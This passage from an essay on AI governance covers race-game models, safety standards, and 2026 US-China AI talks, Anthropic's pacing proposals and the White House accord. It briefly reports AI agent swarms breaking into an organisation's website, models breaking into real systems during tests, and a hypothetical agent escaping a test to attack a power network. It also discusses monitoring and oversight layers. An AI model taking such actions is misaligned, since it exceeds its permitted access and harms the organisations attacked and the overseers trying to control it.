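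Early standards can also entrench a worse path. In the example with ten states, suppose the new path is worse than the old one by 3 instead of better by 9. Without trade restrictions, six states would have to adopt it before the rest followed. With trade restrictions, four would be enough, and all ten would end at 24 instead of 27. Four governments might adopt the worse path because their own companies sold the technology. They might also adopt it in good faith, for example by requiring readable reasoning just before researchers found a better way to monitor models.

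States could reduce this risk by writing standards around results, so that any method that was safe enough would qualify. But experience with the tanker rules suggests that requirements for results are hard to enforce, while requirements for equipment are easy to enforce. A reasonable compromise is to require a visible feature and set a date to review the requirement. The Montreal Protocol needed revision because many of the chemicals that replaced CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 its members amended it at Kigali to phase them down. A standard for AI would need revising far sooner, perhaps every year, and companies that had paid to meet the old version would lobby to keep it.

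Shared research, even on safety, may also make a race more dangerous. In the worked race game, two states that trust each other both choose care when the fast path has a 50% risk of disaster, and each gets a payoff of 57. Suppose a joint laboratory reduces the risk to 30% and gives the result to everyone. The fast path is then better for each state whatever its rival does, so both take it and get 42. If they had already been racing, the same discovery would have raised each state's payoff from 30 to 42. The effect of safety research therefore depends partly on whether states were holding back because of the danger.

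A joint laboratory should give priority to research that speeds up the careful path, since that research does not have this drawback. The distinction is not always clear in practice, because a better understanding of how neural networks learn could help both paths. CFG's request for competitive computing power is also a problem, because a laboratory that can train a leading model becomes another competitor. The laboratory's members could publish safety tests and monitoring tools while keeping training methods confidential, but outsiders would then have to trust the laboratory's intentions unless they could inspect it.

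## What the United States and China have agreed and refused

Most plans to change AI's direction need the United States and China to join or at least tolerate them. Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. By early December, their governments had agreed to discuss AI's risks and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they had not agreed to slow development or to favour one kind of AI over another.

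In the table, "information" covers talks and outside checks, and "crisis management" covers ways to stop an accident or misunderstanding from turning into a conflict.

| Date | Step | Who took it | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Promise that humans will decide on any use of nuclear weapons | Both governments | Crisis management |
| May 2026 | Agreement to begin new talks on AI safety | Both governments | Information |
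| 12 September | Call to slow AI development | Anthropic's chief executive, backed by rivals | Speed and information |
| Late September | Dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | Both governments | Information |
| Late September | Channel for reporting AI incidents | Both governments | Crisis management |
| 29 September | White House accord on safety controls | President Trump and six companies | Information |
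| 19 November | Reported understanding on military decisions | Both governments | Crisis management |
| 30 November | Training delay and proposed legal limits | Anthropic and OpenAI | Speed, and perhaps direction |

### Before September

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI's risks. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep the decision to use nuclear weapons. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report from Centrum.cz, treats this pledge as the precedent for later promises. The pledge was an easy one, since a leader who left that decision to a machine would lose control of his own weapons. It rules out one use of AI and does not affect which methods companies develop.

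Trump and Xi agreed on a new round of AI safety talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Former American officials defended the talks as a way to learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). That may have been a good argument in Washington, but it also gave Chinese officials a reason to reveal less.

### The September call to slow down

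In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies petitioned the American government to support a way to deliberately pace AI development, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. His main reasons were that AI was becoming able to improve itself and that, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had worked together to break into another organisation's website. He feared that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

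Amodei proposed pacing AI development without asking anyone to stop training models. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), summarises the plan in three steps: companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic governments would work with industry to govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls.

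Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, thought the direction was correct but the details were unfinished. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to adopt the outside evaluators. Such agreement between rivals was unusual, but of the three only Altman committed his company to a specific measure, and outside evaluators don't by themselves slow AI development.

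Amodei also ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. Getting both countries to test models before release would be harder. The hardest would be a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models develop better versions of themselves with little human help.

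Amodei compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other. He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage. But he also warned that China could become dominant if the United States held back and China broke its word. The sacrifice is therefore small only if both countries slow down. That would be far harder to verify than a missile cap, because inspectors would have to work out what a data centre is doing instead of counting missiles.

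American politicians mostly objected that a slowdown would help China. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (ChinaTechNews, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge and that AI companies could regulate themselves (Qi, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, 2026). Amodei had not proposed a moratorium, so Johnson was partly objecting to a different plan.

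Chinese officials objected to how the essay treated their country. In it, Amodei asked Washington not to sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on China's remote use of foreign data centres. China's commerce ministry called the plan a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). On 14 September Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, warned that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would obstruct global governance of AI, the state-run Global Times reported. Guo was answering a question about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger American security, so his warning was not a considered verdict on slowing down.

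### A dialogue and an incident channel

Within days, the two governments were discussing AI in their trade negotiations, led by Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026).

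The channel could be useful even if neither country trusts the other much. If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese company's test and broke into an American power company's network, American officials might mistake this for an attack by the Chinese government and retaliate. A prompt warning from Beijing could prevent that, and the only harm to China would be some embarrassment.

The governments still had to settle what counts as an incident. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed questions for the November talks: which events each side must report, how quickly, what it must share, and what happens if it does not. It quoted someone involved in the Chinese negotiations, who said the specific issues were left to November because there wasn't enough time. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*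 (2026) reported that, as of 17 November, public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

A low reporting threshold would have given the United States many incidents to report. By mid-September, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during tests, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed others. A high threshold would spare both countries embarrassment, but might exclude smaller failures that could help them anticipate a larger one.

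### The White House accord and "super intelligence"

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes its four layers of oversight. Each company should monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and biological threats, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the process.

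The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass different checks. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord doesn't require any particular design feature, such as readable reasoning, but those standards could affect AI's direction if they required one.

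The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". The new term takes the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, according to the text of the order printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. When American officials now speak of a dialogue on superintelligence, they mean AI in general, while researchers still use the word only for a machine far beyond human ability. Any promise to limit superintelligence would need to define the term, or one government might think the promise covered every chatbot while the other thought it covered nothing yet built.

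At the signing, Trump said that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that there would probably be no second place. That belief makes restraint harder. In the worked race game, where coming second is worth 20, two states that trust each other both choose care only once the fast path carries a 39% risk of disaster. If coming second were worth nothing, that threshold would rise to 47%.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

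In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the coming talks were meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This resembles the second of Amodei's possible agreements, but exchanging best practices does not oblige anyone to run the tests.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent then told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also reports the version from Xinhua, China's state news agency, in which Xi said the countries should work together to prevent security risks and ensure that AI "remains under human control". The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned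 no specific limits on military systems.

The understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding might allow a commander to approve a whole operation and let software choose every target, or it might require a commander to approve each strike. The armed forces could keep the same AI models under either reading, because the two differ only in what the commander must approve.

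The leaders also disagree about who should write the rules. Trump said at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. China wants the United Nations to lead on regulation, according to Xataka's *Anthropic y OpenAI dicen haber levantado el pie del acelerador*. An agreement between the two governments alone would avoid this dispute but leave out the other countries whose customers and chip factories matter.

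The second round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (聯合新聞網). Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* that the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear in early December.

### American delays and a Chinese refusal

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, went further than the first. Anthropic would delay pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January, and wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Amodei wants American law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026). Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 other employees, according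 to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September. Hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Developers would have to demonstrate safeguards before going further.

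How much these delays matter depends on the American lead, which Amodei puts at 6 to 12 months. If the lead is closer to the 93 days that Raschka measured for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a six-week delay is nearly half of it. But Anthropic will recover some of the time because its smaller research projects are continuing.

At a forum in Hong Kong two days later, prominent Chinese experts rejected a general slowdown. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, said development came first. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and the market to set the pace, with strict safety rules and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation. Their advice fits the foreign ministry's earlier emphasis on developing AI for everyone's benefit, but it is not government policy.

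### Whether slowing down would protect the leaders

The Chinese analysts quoted by Global Times think the American companies want to turn a short technical lead into permanent rules. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, described the companies as racers trying to become rule-setters. The newspaper noted that Amodei's first essay came the day after news of Anthropic's plans to go public, and that the company had recently signed computing deals worth tens of billions of dollars. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra the same month.

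Amodei could answer that Anthropic later postponed a flagship model, which a company that only wanted to hinder others would not need to do. He also says in his essay that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. But the company's own decisions, and its own account of them, are unlikely to reassure Beijing.

The Chinese charge is stronger against some designs than others. Suppose an American developer is three months ahead, and both countries' developers slow to half speed. The Chinese developer then needs six months to reach the American's current position, so an equal speed limit makes the lead last longer. A ceiling shortens the lead, because the leader has to wait there while others catch up. OpenAI's proposal is closer to a ceiling, at least until the leader demonstrates the safeguards that let it move on. But Amodei also supports stronger measures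 against distillation, which would make it harder for followers to catch up under either design.

David Sacks, a former White House AI official who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, makes a domestic version of the charge. He calls the slowdown proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies shape regulation to keep out competitors. After the second essay, he said Anthropic was lobbying for a law that would cover models trained with 10^25 FLOP or more, though frontier models use about 10^27. A start-up that adapted an open-weight model of that size might then have to meet all of the law's requirements. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, a Korean opinion piece, adds that large companies can afford compliance staff and small ones cannot.

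The lower threshold has a safety argument in its favor. If efficiency improves tenfold each year, as Epoch AI estimates, a developer two years from now could do with 10^25 FLOP what takes 10^27 today. That doesn't justify putting the same burden on every start-up now. Congress could start with a higher threshold and lower it as methods improve, or exempt companies that make only minor changes to someone else's model. Sacks is right that the companies subject to a rule shouldn't choose its threshold, but the danger those companies describe could still be real.

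### Antitrust law, investors and chips

American antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to agree to restrict what they produce, and it is unclear whether regulators would let AI companies coordinate a slowdown. Amodei has asked for limited exemptions. Altman says OpenAI need not wait for one to work on safety. A company can invite evaluators or postpone a model on its own. But a company in a trust dilemma would want to promise to slow down if its rivals do the same, and that promise is an agreement between competitors, so it carries the antitrust risk.

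Shareholders may be less of an obstacle to short delays than people feared. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November, and its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of Amodei's second essay, though one morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors would react to a year's delay. Altman has put off OpenAI's listing until at least 2027.

The incident channel also depends on companies telling their governments what has gone wrong. Amodei wants a federal law requiring companies to report serious incidents publicly, and Gong also wants compulsory reporting, which suggests that existing rules are weak in both countries. Until reporting is compulsory, either government might first hear of an accident from its victims abroad. China is preparing a comprehensive AI law. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told 玉渊谭天 that his state could try out cooperation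 before the federal government does.

Export controls make all of this harder. The United States requires licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China and has recently tightened limits on China's access to more advanced ones through data centres in other countries. In 2023, China began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, metals used in some chips. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s as they try to build their own chip industry. If they succeed, the United States will have less to offer in exchange for restraint.

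Amodei wants to keep the controls partly because a secure lead would let American companies slow down without being overtaken. The same controls give China a reason to refuse, since it would be promising to hold back while its rival kept it short of chips. Offering more chips in return for limits that inspectors could check might persuade China, but it would shrink the lead that makes Americans willing to slow down.

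### What could affect a development path

None of the steps the two governments have agreed on would make a developer change methods, but they might produce evidence that one method is more dangerous than another. So far, the governments have promised only a way to communicate. If the incident channel led to shared records of accidents, as 玉渊谭天 hopes, and most of the accidents involved agents of one design, both governments would have grounds to restrict that design.

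In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, Abiri (2026) argues that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Common tests could influence which development path companies take if one kind of model could pass them more easily than another. Companies would then have a commercial reason to try that kind, without fearing that a rival in the other country could skip the tests. The tests would need to be compulsory, which is more than Bessent has proposed.

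The United States and China may have the best chance of agreeing on limits to recursive self-improvement, where Amodei and Gao are closer than they are on the speed of AI development. Amodei wants a delay before a new model helps to build the next one. Gao would restrict only systems that could exceed their design or change their own goals. An agreement on such systems would limit one kind of AI, so Chinese officials could accept it without conceding that AI as a whole should slow down.

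Governments would still have to define these systems and check what companies use their models for. A delay might stop familiar methods from getting even further ahead, but it would also hold up automated research into neglected ones.
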